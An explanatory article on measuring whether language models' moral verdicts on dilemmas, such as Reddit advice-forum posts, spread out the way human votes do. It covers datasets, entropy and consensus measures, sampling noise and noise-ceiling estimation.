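# Comparing the spread of language model moral verdicts with human moral disagreement

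## What is being compared, and why the spread matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a moral verdict to almost anyone who asks. Researchers comparing those verdicts with human opinion have often checked only whether the model matches the majority view. But people often disagree about whether an act was wrong, so newer work also takes the minority into account, testing whether a model's verdicts on a dilemma are distributed in the same way as people's votes.

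Take a question from an advice forum on the discussion site Reddit, where people describe something they did and strangers vote on whether they behaved badly. Was the writer wrong not to pay for a brother's graduate school? Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, quote it as an example of the forum's titles. Suppose that 100 people read the whole story, and that 60 find the refusal acceptable and 40 do not. (These counts are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

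Russo and colleagues point out that earlier studies of the forum typically kept only the majority opinion or the most popular comment. This labels the dilemma "acceptable" and discards the 40 dissenting votes. The dilemma then has the same label as one that 98 of 100 people judged acceptable. Dilemmas with almost identical votes can also get opposite labels, since a 51 to 49 split becomes "acceptable" and a 49 to 51 split becomes "unacceptable".

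Scoring against the majority label also affects which model looks better. Suppose 60% of voters call an action acceptable, model A answers "acceptable" every time, and model B answers "acceptable" on 60 tries out of 100. A scores 100% against the label and B scores 60%, but B matches the votes exactly, while A overstates the majority by 40 percentage points. A is also better at guessing how a randomly chosen voter voted, because it is right 60% of the time and B only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model can therefore lose accuracy by matching the spread of votes more closely.

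### The quantities

The **human vote distribution** is the share of people who give each verdict on one dilemma. For the refusal, it is 0.6 acceptable and 0.4 unacceptable.

A model's **verdict distribution** is the set of shares or probabilities it gives to the possible verdicts on a dilemma, however researchers obtain them. Russo and colleagues asked a model about each dilemma once for every human vote on it, and counted its answers as votes. For model A, the shares would be 1 and 0. **Distributional alignment** is how closely the model's distribution matches the human one. With only two verdicts, the gap is the difference between the human and model shares for either verdict, so shares of 0.6 and 1 give a gap of 0.4.

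Two further numbers describe how divided a distribution is. The **consensus score** is the share of votes held by the most common verdict, here 0.6. With two verdicts it runs from 0.5 (evenly split) to 1.0 (unanimous). **Entropy** is a measure of spread that takes every verdict's share into account:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of verdict y and the sum runs over all the verdicts. It is zero when all votes agree and highest when they divide evenly, which for two verdicts means a maximum of 1 bit. For the refusal it comes to 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or 0.97 bits. For model A it is 0.

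| People out of 100 who find the act acceptable | Majority label | Consensus score | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | acceptable | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 98 | acceptable | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 80 | acceptable | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 60 | acceptable | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 51 | acceptable | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 40 | unacceptable | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Entropy changes little in the middle of the range. Going from 51 votes to 60 lowers it by 0.03, while going from 98 to 100 lowers it by 0.14. By this measure, a 60/40 dilemma is therefore almost as divided as possible. Neither entropy nor the consensus score shows which way the votes lean, so both are the same in the rows for 60 and 40. A model that called the refusal acceptable 40 times out of 100 would match people on both measures, but its share of "acceptable" verdicts would be 20 points lower than theirs.

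Splits this close are fairly common. Russo and colleagues kept 1,618 forum dilemmas for their tests, and 324 of them had a consensus score between 0.5 and 0.6.

### Three questions to put to a model

A researcher can put the graduate school dilemma to a model in several ways, and reports of what a model "believes" often run them together:

- Is the refusal acceptable? (What verdict does the model give?)
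- Is it still acceptable on the hundredth time of asking? (How much does the model's own verdict vary?)
- What share of people would find it acceptable? (What does the model predict about people?)

A model can answer "acceptable" to a moral question on all 100 tries and also correctly estimate that the public is split 60/40. These answers are consistent, since many people are sure of their own view while knowing that the country is divided. But a study that counts the repeated verdicts will report that the model misses the disagreement entirely, while a study that asks for the percentage will report that it captures the disagreement exactly.

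Language models can estimate the spread of human moral judgments more accurately than their own repeated ratings reproduce it. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 Americans rate the morality of short scenarios, 144 in all, and ran the same scenarios through four models released between 2023 and 2025. In one condition, each model rated each scenario 500 times. In others, it estimated the human answers directly, for example by stating what proportion of people would choose each point on the scale. The repeated ratings were consistently among the worst matches to the human spread. The direct estimates were generally closer, though the best way of asking differed from model to model. GPT-5 could also partly predict which scenarios would divide people, as its estimates of the spread correlated at 0.53 with the actual spread.

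The gap also appears outside ethics. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model the exact bias of a coin and instructed it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to heads and tails as its next word were badly off, but the odds it wrote out as text were much closer to the true bias.

Predictions about people need careful wording too, because what people do can differ from what they judge right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which someone witnesses a crime and knows the culprit more or less well. Six models answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would. In a pair of answers the paper presents as typical, OpenAI's o3-mini said that it is right to report a best friend who burgles a house,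 but that people do not. For every model, the median rate of "yes" to the question about rightness was above 0.9. The rates were much lower for what people do and depended heavily on how close the friend or relative was, while the models' own decisions stayed near their judgments of what was right. This is good evidence that a model's answer depends on which question it gets, but little evidence about whether models can predict moral votes, since a person may think that reporting a friend is right and still keep quiet.

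Another source of confusion arises when researchers read probabilities from a model instead of counting its answers. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, a study built on votes from the same Reddit forum, note that a probability of 0.5 could mean either a 50% chance that everyone picks a verdict or complete certainty that half of them do. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, show that each reading needs its own test. If a probability expresses the model's confidence, nine in ten of the predictions it makes at 0.9 should be correct. If it describes people, 0.9 should equal the share of people who choose that answer on each item. A model can pass one test and fail the other, and Baan and colleagues argue against using a single number for both purposes.

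Asking a model how confident it is does not clearly separate the two either. In the experiment by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5's stated confidence roughly predicted human disagreement, tending to be lower when human ratings were more spread out (a correlation of −0.44), but it was unrelated to how far the model's own rating was from the human average.

### Describing moral judgments and making them

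The fact that 60 of 100 people accept the refusal does not settle whether it was acceptable. Lourie and colleagues use two terms from philosophy for this distinction. Descriptive ethics is the study of the moral judgments people make, and prescriptive ethics is the study of the judgments they ought to make. Matching the votes is a descriptive goal, so a model can achieve it without any of its verdicts being right, just as an election forecast can be accurate even if the worse candidate wins.

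Of the questions above, only the one about people's views is plainly descriptive, and a survey can check its answer. "Is the refusal acceptable?" is a moral question. When researchers ask a model this question 100 times and compare the tally with human votes, they are using moral verdicts to estimate how people's views are divided. This makes a mismatch hard to interpret, because a tally of 100 to 0 might come from a model that represents public opinion poorly, or from one that represents it well but gives the same considered verdict every time. The tally alone cannot distinguish these cases, though asking the model separately about people's views can help. Measuring how closely the tallies match also cannot settle whether a model ought to divide its own verdicts as people divide theirs, because that is a normative question.

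### How disagreement became data

For a long time, people who built datasets for machine learning collected a few labels for each item, took the majority and assumed that the dissenters had made mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested that assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, which studied judgments about language rather than ethics. They had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale, judging how likely one sentence was to be true if the other was.

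If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around one true answer in a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings per pair, fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several curves to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ten. One curve was enough for most pairs. But 20% had a substantial second group of opinion, and the mixtures tended to predict the held-back ratings better, which they would not do if the extra groups had arisen by chance. Ratings also varied more when people had the context of a whole paragraph than when they saw only a sentence or a single word, although the fatigue of rating longer texts could explain part of the increase.

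Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the current term for plausible variation in the answers people give, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the views cannot all be right. That choice is easier to defend for an ambiguous sentence, which may really have two readings, than for a moral dilemma, where many philosophers would say that at least one side is mistaken. We can compare distributions without settling whether anyone is mistaken, because the 40 dissenting votes are real votes either way. We still need to tell them apart from careless clicks, which Plank counts among the open problems.

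*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is. The choice of population matters because Reddit voters and a national sample may split differently over the brother's tuition, and a model cannot match both if they do.

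The definition also applies to the answers a model gives, not to its estimates of how people would answer. A model that always answers "acceptable" fails it, even if the model correctly estimates that the public splits 60/40. This suits some of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, such as simulating a population or testing a survey before fielding it, where each answer stands in for one person's. They do not want such randomness everywhere, for example where a model's behavior has to be tightly controlled.

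### Overconfident and falsely divided

A model's verdicts on a dilemma can be more spread out or more concentrated than the human votes, and the model is **overconfident** when they are more concentrated. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives an example in which people and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated a person who always pays off debts before buying food for their children. Positive ratings meant moral and negative ones immoral. People's ratings averaged −0.32 with a standard deviation of 2.34, meaning that some condemned this and others approved. GPT-4o-mini's ratings averaged 3.81 with a standard deviation of 0.06. It gave almost the same rating, 3.7, to a version about buying things for oneself, so its overconfidence may come from missing the moral difference the children make rather than from a firm moral view.

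A model is **falsely divided** when its verdicts are split on a dilemma where people largely agree. Lourie and colleagues collected an anecdote about a man who said "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door before a salesperson could speak. All seven people who voted took his side. Seven votes are few, but if a larger poll gave a similar result, a model that called the man's behavior acceptable in 55 of 100 tries would be falsely divided.

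Both errors can occur in the same kind of system. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared their human ratings with the probabilities from BERT, an earlier language model that they had trained separately on each of their source datasets. BERT put nearly all its probability on one answer for some pairs that split people, and divided it among several answers for some pairs on which people agreed. Much of this depended on the dataset rather than the individual pair. On one dataset BERT nearly always divided its probability among several answers, while on another it typically put nearly all of it on one.

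Averages can hide such errors. Suppose people split 60/40 over the tuition and 100/0 over the salesperson, while a model splits 100/0 over the tuition and 60/40 over the salesperson. The model's average entropy matches theirs, but it is 40 points off on both dilemmas.

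## Choosing human data that keeps the votes

Several public datasets keep the votes on each dilemma, but what counts as a vote varies. It can be a stranger's verdict in a Reddit comment, a paid worker's choice between two actions, or a guess about what other people think. Some items have five votes and others have thousands. The tested models may also have seen some of the dilemmas in training, possibly with the votes.

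### Counting verdicts on a Reddit forum

Much of the data on everyday dilemmas comes from the Reddit advice forum r/AmITheAsshole, where readers vote by replying with one of five abbreviations: YTA (the poster is in the wrong), NTA (the other party is), ESH (everyone is), NAH (no one is) or INFO (the story needs more detail). Under the forum's rules, a verdict counts only if the comment replies directly to the post (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*).

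For the Scruples dataset, Lourie and colleagues gathered 32,766 of these stories, which they call anecdotes, from November 2018 to April 2019, along with 626,714 verdicts. The average is 19 votes per anecdote, but the median is only eight because some posts drew thousands more votes than others. With eight votes, one person changing their vote moves a verdict's share by 12.5 percentage points. This is one reason Lourie and colleagues also devised a way to estimate the best score any model could reach on such data.

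A program extracted the verdicts by searching the comments for the abbreviations and their variants, after other rules had removed deleted comments, moderators' notices and very short replies. Lourie and colleagues then checked a sample of 625 comments by hand. The program had found 94% of the verdicts against the other party, but only 86% of those that blamed no one and 78% of the requests for more information. At these rates, an even split between "the other party is wrong" and "no one is wrong" would appear as about 52/48, which is a small error next to the noise in eight votes. The rates are also rough, since the sample probably contains only a few dozen "no one" verdicts.

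Posters can edit their stories after reading the comments, and those edits could give away the verdict. Lourie and colleagues took the original wording from a bot that copies posts into the comments, and discarded posts without a copy. A model tested on Scruples reads the story as it first appeared, although some late voters may have read an edited version.

Chen and colleagues wanted many more votes per dilemma. They started with 102,998 posts from 2013 to April 2020 and kept the 9,998 that had at least 50 usable verdicts, which removed about 90% of the posts. From these they chose 135 for a dataset called MoralMoments, with 54,827 verdicts in all and a median of 215 per dilemma. They deliberately favored divided cases, and in 105 of the 135, between 30% and 50% of voters took the minority side. They also left out rare topics and potentially distressing ones, such as death, race and sex.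 MoralMoments therefore has fairly precise vote shares, but only for a narrow selection of dilemmas that attracted many voters.

Reddit users can also vote comments up or down. Counting these would add many more votes, but Chen and colleagues decided not to use them. Reddit shows only the total at the time of collection, so nobody can reproduce the count later, and the votes tend to go to the verdict that is already winning.

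### From five verdicts to two

Researchers often reduce the five verdicts to two, and how they do it can change the result. Chen and colleagues counted "everyone is wrong" against the poster and "no one is wrong" in the poster's favor, and dropped requests for information. Russo and colleagues kept only YTA and NTA for their Moral Dilemma Dataset.

Suppose 100 people vote on a post, 40 for NTA, 35 for YTA, 20 for ESH and 5 for NAH. If a researcher discards the ESH and NAH votes, 53% of the remaining voters side with the poster. If the researcher instead counts ESH as YTA and NAH as NTA, only 45% do, and the majority verdict flips.

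Russo and colleagues report that YTA and NTA made up 98.6% of the comments they collected, so the choice hardly matters for their data. In Scruples, the same two verdicts made up only 84% of the votes. The forum's habits may have changed between 2019 and 2024, or the two teams may have counted differently. Either way, any comparison of the datasets should apply the same rule to both.

### Posts that models may have seen

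A model's Reddit training data may include both a post and the comments that judge it, so a model that matches the votes may be recalling them. Models also tend to favor the narrator, who on this forum is the person being judged. Russo and colleagues built the Moral Dilemma Dataset with both problems in mind.

They collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. They used GPT-4o-mini to retell each story without the forum's typical framing, then asked it three times whether each retelling still resembled content from the forum. They dropped every story it flagged even once, which left 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) and 51,776 votes, an average of 32 votes per dilemma.

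To check that the rewritten stories had kept their meaning, Russo and colleagues showed 100 people five dilemmas each, in either original or rewritten form. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about who the narrator was, what kind of issue was at stake, how many parties were involved and which action was to be judged. Between 86% and 92% of the answers about the rewritten versions matched the most common answer about the originals.

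This is decent evidence that the basic facts survived, but it doesn't show whether people would vote the same way on the new text. The voters read a first-person account with its excuses and pleading, while the models read a summary, which can keep every fact and still make someone sound more or less reasonable than the original did.

A retelling can also make it unclear whose behavior is being judged. One printed in the paper describes a woman who struggles to keep the house clean after a car accident, while her husband refuses to help, criticizes the mess and withholds money. The models had to decide whether "the main actor's behavior" was acceptable. The summary mentions nothing that the woman obviously did wrong, and a reader could easily take the husband to be the main actor. A model that did so might answer "unacceptable" while agreeing completely with voters who sided with the woman.

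The rewriting reduced the pull toward the narrator. Russo and colleagues measured the gap between model and human verdicts with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On the original posts, it was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but above 0.35 when more than 90% were against the narrator. After rewriting, the two figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

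The evidence on memorization is weaker. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a text looked like a forum post, not whether a model had memorized the story. A model could recognize an unusual plot in any wording, and Russo and colleagues accept that no filter can fully rule out earlier exposure. They also tested GPT-4o-mini on its own retellings. Posts from late 2024 were too recent for some older models to have trained on, but models released in 2026 may well have done so.

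Newly written scenarios are a more direct remedy. Dillion and colleagues took 72 moral scenarios from earlier studies and wrote a new version of each, changing morally relevant details such as the harm done or the person's intent. Four models' ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones, and the models' errors were not significantly larger on the new ones. Familiarity with the old scenarios may have helped a little, but it cannot explain most of the match. These results concern average ratings; for the spread, Dillion and colleagues report that their comparison of prompting methods came out the same when they used only the new scenarios. Later models may train on new scenarios once they are published, so the test needs fresh ones from time to time.

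Some of the figures that Russo and colleagues give for their dataset also need checking before anyone relies on them:

- They put the average number of repliers at 42 per post, but their totals work out at about 30.
- They give the final shares as 63% YTA and 27% NTA, which add up to 90% in a dataset with only two verdicts. These shares also lean against the poster, whereas 59% of the verdicts in the larger collection that Chen and colleagues drew on were in the poster's favor.
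- The five consensus bands, from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0, contain 324, 324, 324, 323 and 323 dilemmas. Such even counts would be surprising in an unselected sample, so the 324 closest splits may not show how common close splits are on the forum.

None of this prevents a comparison dilemma by dilemma, but researchers should recompute the totals from the data itself.

### Asking recruited people

Researchers can avoid some of the forum's problems by paying people to answer. For the second part of Scruples, Lourie and colleagues shortened the forum's titles to brief descriptions of actions and randomly matched them into 10,000 pairs. Five crowd workers judged which action in each pair was less ethical, and five more judged the pairs reserved for development and testing. In one pair, all five thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in the library was worse than putting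 parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

With five votes, the consensus score can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. Lourie and colleagues screened workers with a method that scores reliability partly by how much workers agree with one another. This removes careless workers but may also remove some with unusual opinions. Since every vote compares two actions, a 5 to 0 result does not mean that anyone thought either action was wrong.

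A subset of *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) looks better suited to studying disagreement, because its 400 rules of thumb have 50 annotators each. The full dataset contains 292,000 rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", and most have a single annotator.

These 50 answers, however, are estimates of public agreement rather than the workers' own verdicts. Forbes and colleagues told workers to record the judgment that the rule itself expresses, whether or not they shared it. The workers then estimated what portion of people would agree, choosing from five ranges between "under 1%" and "over 90%". If a rule divided the public evenly and every worker knew it, all 50 would choose "about 50%". Their answers would have zero entropy, so a researcher who treated them as votes would conclude that everyone agreed, even though public disagreement was at its maximum.

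The subset can still serve as a collection of human guesses about public opinion. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models the same question about agreement and compared their answers with the most common human answer. The annotators were 100 US residents, so each labeled about 200 of the 400 rules on average, and an annotator who tended to guess high would affect about half the set.

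The guesses also differ a great deal from one worker to the next. Galarnyk and colleagues measured the human annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was −0.032. It can be low because most rules attract similar answers, so this does not prove that the workers were guessing blindly, but it is a reason not to treat their estimates as the true level of public agreement.

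The scenarios from Dillion and colleagues come closest to an ordinary opinion poll. The participants matched the US population on ethnicity, gender and age, and gave their own ratings from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split the ratings into random halves, and the two halves' average ratings for a scenario typically differed by a mean of 0.23 points. Given how widely the ratings varied, that implies very roughly 90 ratings per scenario. To turn this scale into two verdicts, a researcher has to choose a cutoff and decide how to treat answers of 0, the neutral point.

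Other well-known datasets identify dilemmas as hard but don't record how people divide over them. MoralChoice has 687 scenarios of low ambiguity and 680 of high ambiguity, each with two possible actions. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that annotators marked whether each action breaks any of ten common moral rules, such as the rule against killing. In the high-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to respect a family member's wish for assisted suicide, both actions break at least one rule.

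We cannot predict how people would vote on a scenario just from knowing that it puts rules in conflict. They might split 50/50 on one scenario that MoralChoice labels high-ambiguity and 90/10 on another. Researchers can therefore use MoralChoice to test whether a model is less certain about hard cases than easy ones, but not whether its uncertainty matches the level of human disagreement. The everyday-morality part of ETHICS, a benchmark from 2021, has a single label for each scenario, so reproducing a split does not improve a model's score.

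| Dataset | Items | Votes per item | What one vote is | Who voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples, anecdotes | 32,766 | median 8 | one of five verdicts on a story | Reddit commenters, 2018–19 |
| Scruples, action pairs | 10,000 | 5 (10 for development and test pairs) | which of two actions is less ethical | screened crowd workers |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | 1,618 | 32 on average | YTA or NTA, on the original post | Reddit commenters, 2024 |
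| MoralMoments | 135 | median 215, at least 51 | poster at fault or not | Reddit commenters, up to 2020 |
| Social Chemistry 101, subset | 400 | 50 | a guess at how many people agree with a rule | 100 US crowd workers |
| US scenario set | 144 | very roughly 90 | a rating from −4 to +4 | 727 people, matched to the US population |
| MoralChoice | 1,367 | no votes | whether an action breaks a moral rule | annotators |

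### Voters who can see other votes

Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies on the forum, partly to make the votes more independent, but someone who replies directly may still have read the earlier verdicts.

Chen and colleagues tested how much such information matters. They showed 2,159 people two dilemmas each from MoralMoments and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating. Some participants then learned how the forum had split, some learned how certain the commenters on each side had sounded, and some learned both. A control group chose a topic label for the dilemma instead. Everyone then gave a new verdict and confidence rating.

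In the control group, 5.3% of responses weakened, meaning that the person changed their verdict or became less confident. Among people who had seen how the forum split, 15.9% of responses weakened. The rate was 27.3% for those who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Among people who saw only how certain each side was, 18.5% of responses weakened when the person's own side sounded less certain than the other, and 5.3% when it sounded at least as certain.

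Participants saw no arguments, so any change in their views came from seeing the split alone. Still, in about 84% of responses, people were as confident as before or more so. Some of the rest only became less confident, which would not change their vote.

We can't tell from the experiment how far the forum's own vote shares have shifted. Unlike many commenters, the participants had committed to a verdict before they saw the split. Commenters also read other people's reasons, and some arrive before there is a majority to follow. But the direction of the shift is fairly clear. If people in the minority are more likely to give way, the recorded votes will be more lopsided than private opinion, and a model that matched private opinion exactly would seem too evenly divided. Because the votes influence one another, 215 comments also contain less information than 215 independent answers.

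The 4,318 first verdicts in this experiment, about 32 per dilemma, could help measure the problem because participants gave them before seeing any information about other people's votes. Comparing them with the forum's shares would show how far the two groups differ, although influence between commenters would be only one possible reason for a gap.

### Who the voters are, and what they understood

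Commenters can skip a post if they find it dull or cannot decide, so the votes probably overrepresent people with a clear opinion. Russo and colleagues note that the forum has more than 22 million members but attracts people who are comfortable discussing personal matters in public, and that its votes likely reflect Western, English-speaking norms. Few commenters give their age or gender, which makes it hard to reweight the votes to match a national population.

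Recruited samples also have limits. The workers behind the Social Chemistry subset all lived in the United States. Dillion and colleagues matched their sample to the country on three characteristics, but it could still differ in religion, education or politics, any of which could affect a moral judgment.

People may also disagree because they understood a scenario differently. Dillion and colleagues asked participants how confusing they found the wording of scenarios, including reworded ones from the study with the example about paying debts before buying food for one's children. Some of the reworded scenarios were very odd, such as one about a person who rescued a tree from an injured kitten. Participants found them more confusing than the originals and gave them more varied moral ratings (an average standard deviation of 1.66 against 1.30). Across all the scenarios, the more confusing ones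 tended to have more varied ratings (a correlation of 0.38). Some apparent moral disagreement may therefore be confusion, and asking participants how clear each scenario is would be an easy way to find the items where this is likely.

### Which dataset suits which question

The Scruples anecdotes are among the best data for a broad survey of everyday conflicts. They cover tens of thousands of situations, and a researcher can study overall patterns even though most individual vote shares are unreliable. A claim about a single dilemma is better tested on anecdotes with many votes, or on MoralMoments.

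MoralMoments is well suited to testing whether a model is overconfident on dilemmas that divide people. It is less useful for finding cases where a model's verdicts are split but people mostly agree, because only 30 of its dilemmas have a minority below 30%. The 323 dilemmas in the top consensus band of the Moral Dilemma Dataset are a better starting point for that, provided someone checks that the rewritten stories make clear whose behavior is being judged. Neither dataset can show how often people disagree in everyday life. Chen and colleagues chose dilemmas for MoralMoments that divide people, and the even consensus bands in the Moral Dilemma Dataset make it doubtful that its dilemmas are a natural sample.

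To support a claim about Americans in general, a study needs the scenarios from Dillion and colleagues, whose participants also rated them without seeing a public tally. These scenarios are short, so good results on them may not carry over to long stories with two sides. The 400 rules from Social Chemistry 101 are better suited to testing whether models and people make similar guesses about how widely others share a moral view.

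Collecting new votes is the safest option for a high-stakes comparison. Researchers can write new dilemmas, show people exactly the text that the model will read, and record each person's verdict before they see anyone else's. This costs much more than downloading Reddit comments, so the dataset will probably be small. But if the model's verdicts then differ from the votes, the difference can't be due to voters influencing each other or to the model reading a rewritten version of the story.

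## How many votes are needed, and how well a perfect model could score

Suppose a dilemma divides the public exactly in half. Three people asked about it will all agree 25% of the time, and five will all agree about 6% of the time. (For n people the chance is 2 × 0.5ⁿ, since they can agree on either verdict.) A dataset with few votes per dilemma will therefore include some divisive dilemmas that look settled, and a model that correctly treats these as divisive will lose marks.

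A small sample of votes is more likely to hide a milder split. The median Scruples anecdote has eight voters, and if 80% of the public takes one side, eight voters will all agree 17% of the time. The man who shut the door on a salesperson received seven identical votes, which the same split would produce about one time in five.

Before judging a model, a researcher needs to know the **noise ceiling**, which is the best score a perfect predictor could reach when the human distribution comes from the same limited set of votes. If the score measures error, the ceiling is the smallest error anyone should expect.

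### The error in an observed share

Let p be the true share of people who find an act acceptable, and let n people, chosen at random, vote independently. The observed share varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.5/√n for an even split. The average distance from the center of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations, so for an even split the observed share will differ from p by about 0.4/√n on average.

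With two verdicts, this error is also the average total variation distance between the votes and a model that knows p exactly. It is smaller for lopsided splits and larger when the model's share also comes from a limited number of answers. If the model also gives n answers and its underlying shares match people's exactly, the expected gap is √2 times as large, or about 0.56/√n at an even split.

| Votes per dilemma | Average error in the human share, 50/50 split | Same, 90/10 split | Average gap for a perfect model that also answers n times, 50/50 split |
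|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The last column matters for studies that ask a model once per human vote, as Russo and colleagues did. At their average of 32 votes, a model that reproduced public opinion perfectly would appear to be about 10 percentage points off on an evenly divided dilemma. Asking the model 500 times would cut this to about 7 points. Asking it more times than that would barely help, because the rest of the error comes from the human votes.

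Averaging the absolute gaps over thousands of dilemmas doesn't remove this error either, because the gaps are never negative and so can't cancel out. Overestimates and underestimates would cancel if a researcher averaged the shares themselves.

Subtracting 7 points from every model's average gap would be a mistake, though, because noise inflates the absolute gap mainly when the model is nearly right. Suppose a model gives "acceptable" a share of 0.9 on an evenly divided dilemma with 32 votes. Noise moves the observed share toward 0.9 about as often as away from it, so the average gap stays at the true value of 0.40.

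Squared error is easier to correct, because there the noise simply adds to the real error:

expected squared gap = (true human share − model share)² + p(1 − p)/n

Nobody knows p, but a researcher can estimate the last term without bias as s(1 − s)/(n − 1), where s is the observed share, and subtract it. Suppose eight people vote 5 to 3 for "acceptable" and the model's share is 0.9. The squared gap is (0.625 − 0.9)², or 0.076, and the noise estimate is 0.625 × 0.375/7, or 0.033, which leaves 0.042. If the model's share also comes from repeated answers, the same formula gives a second amount to subtract. Some dilemmas will end up with negative values, which have to stay in the average because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

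### Why few votes make people look too certain

Small samples also underestimate entropy on average. Five voters on an evenly divided dilemma can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, with entropies of 0, 0.72 and 0.97 bits, all below the true value of 1 bit. Weighted by how often each split occurs, these entropies average 0.83 bits. The average rises to 0.90 with eight votes and 0.98 with 32.

The standard correction, which dates to George Miller's work in 1955, adds (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of verdicts people actually use. For two verdicts and five votes this is 0.14, which raises the average to 0.98. The correction works on averages but can give implausible results for a single dilemma. It raises a 3–2 vote to 1.12 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two verdicts, and adds 0.14 bits to a unanimous vote even if the whole public agrees.

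This bias can make a model look worse or better than it is. Researchers who read a model's probabilities directly get its entropy with no sampling error. If they then compare it with the entropy of five human votes on an evenly divided dilemma, a perfect model will look 0.17 bits too uncertain on average, and a somewhat overconfident model may appear to match people well.

The consensus score is biased in the opposite direction, coming out too high when there are few votes. On an evenly divided dilemma its true value is 0.5, but five votes give 0.69 on average. Even with 32 votes, about 22% of evenly divided dilemmas will have a consensus score above 0.6. When researchers sort dilemmas into bands by their observed scores, some divisive ones therefore land in the high-agreement bands, where a model that correctly splits its verdicts will look more divided than people are. Researchers can avoid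 this by sorting the dilemmas with a random half of the votes and scoring the model against the other half.

### Estimating a perfect model's score on Scruples

The formulas above need the true shares, which a real dataset doesn't provide. Lourie and colleagues found a way to estimate a perfect model's score without them, which they call BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus). They imagine an oracle that knows exactly what share of the community would give each verdict on each story, but doesn't know which people happened to vote. The method then has these steps:

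1. Treat the votes on each story as random draws from that story's true shares. In statistical terms the counts follow a multinomial distribution, the extension of repeated coin flips to several outcomes.
2. Assume that the true shares vary from story to story according to a Dirichlet distribution, a flexible family of distributions over sets of shares. Fit it to the vote counts of all the stories together, so that it reflects how common close splits and near-unanimous verdicts are.
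3. For each story, combine the fitted distribution with the story's own votes. This gives a range of plausible true shares.
4. Draw one set of shares per story from that range, treat it as the oracle's prediction, and score it against the actual votes. Repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

The third step keeps a few votes from looking conclusive. For example, if the fitted distribution for a two-verdict dataset carries the weight of two extra votes for each verdict, a dilemma with five votes to none counts as seven to two. The majority's estimated share is then 0.78 instead of 1.

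Lourie and colleagues scored models by cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(p) over the votes people cast, where p is the probability the model gave to the verdict each vote chose. Lower scores are better. If people split 60/40, a model that predicts 60/40 scores 0.67 in natural logarithms, one that predicts 50/50 scores 0.69, and one that predicts 90/10 scores 0.98. The oracle's score is above zero because people disagree, and on average it equals the entropy of the true shares.

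A model could beat the oracle only by matching the particular votes in the sample. A model that had memorized five votes on each evenly divided dilemma would average 0.83 bits, against 1 bit for the oracle. A score better than the noise ceiling may therefore mean that the model has seen the test votes or that the estimate of the ceiling is wrong.

Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets for which they knew the oracle's real score. BEST's estimate of the oracle's cross-entropy was off by 0.1% on data resembling the anecdotes and by 1.1% with only three votes per item. It was off by 0.4% when the true shares came from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, which breaks the assumption in the second step.

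The simulations did not test the method's other assumptions, that votes are independent and that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict. Both could fail on Reddit. The reply box sits above the existing comments, so people can answer without scrolling through them, but they can also read them first. Outrageous stories may also attract more voters than mundane ones.

The model scores from 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, since the best model was a version of RoBERTa, which is tiny by today's standards. Lourie and colleagues trained it on the dataset's training stories. On the test anecdotes it scored 1.030, compared with a BEST estimate of 0.742 for the oracle. On the pairs of actions, the figures were 0.566 and 0.498.

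These gaps are easier to interpret alongside what a model could score without reading anything. For the pairs, always guessing 50/50 scores 0.693, and RoBERTa had covered about 65% of the distance from that score to the oracle's. For the anecdotes, always predicting the overall frequencies of the five verdicts would score roughly 1.13, and RoBERTa had covered only about a quarter of the distance from there to the oracle's score. The oracle's scores are still useful targets for newer models.

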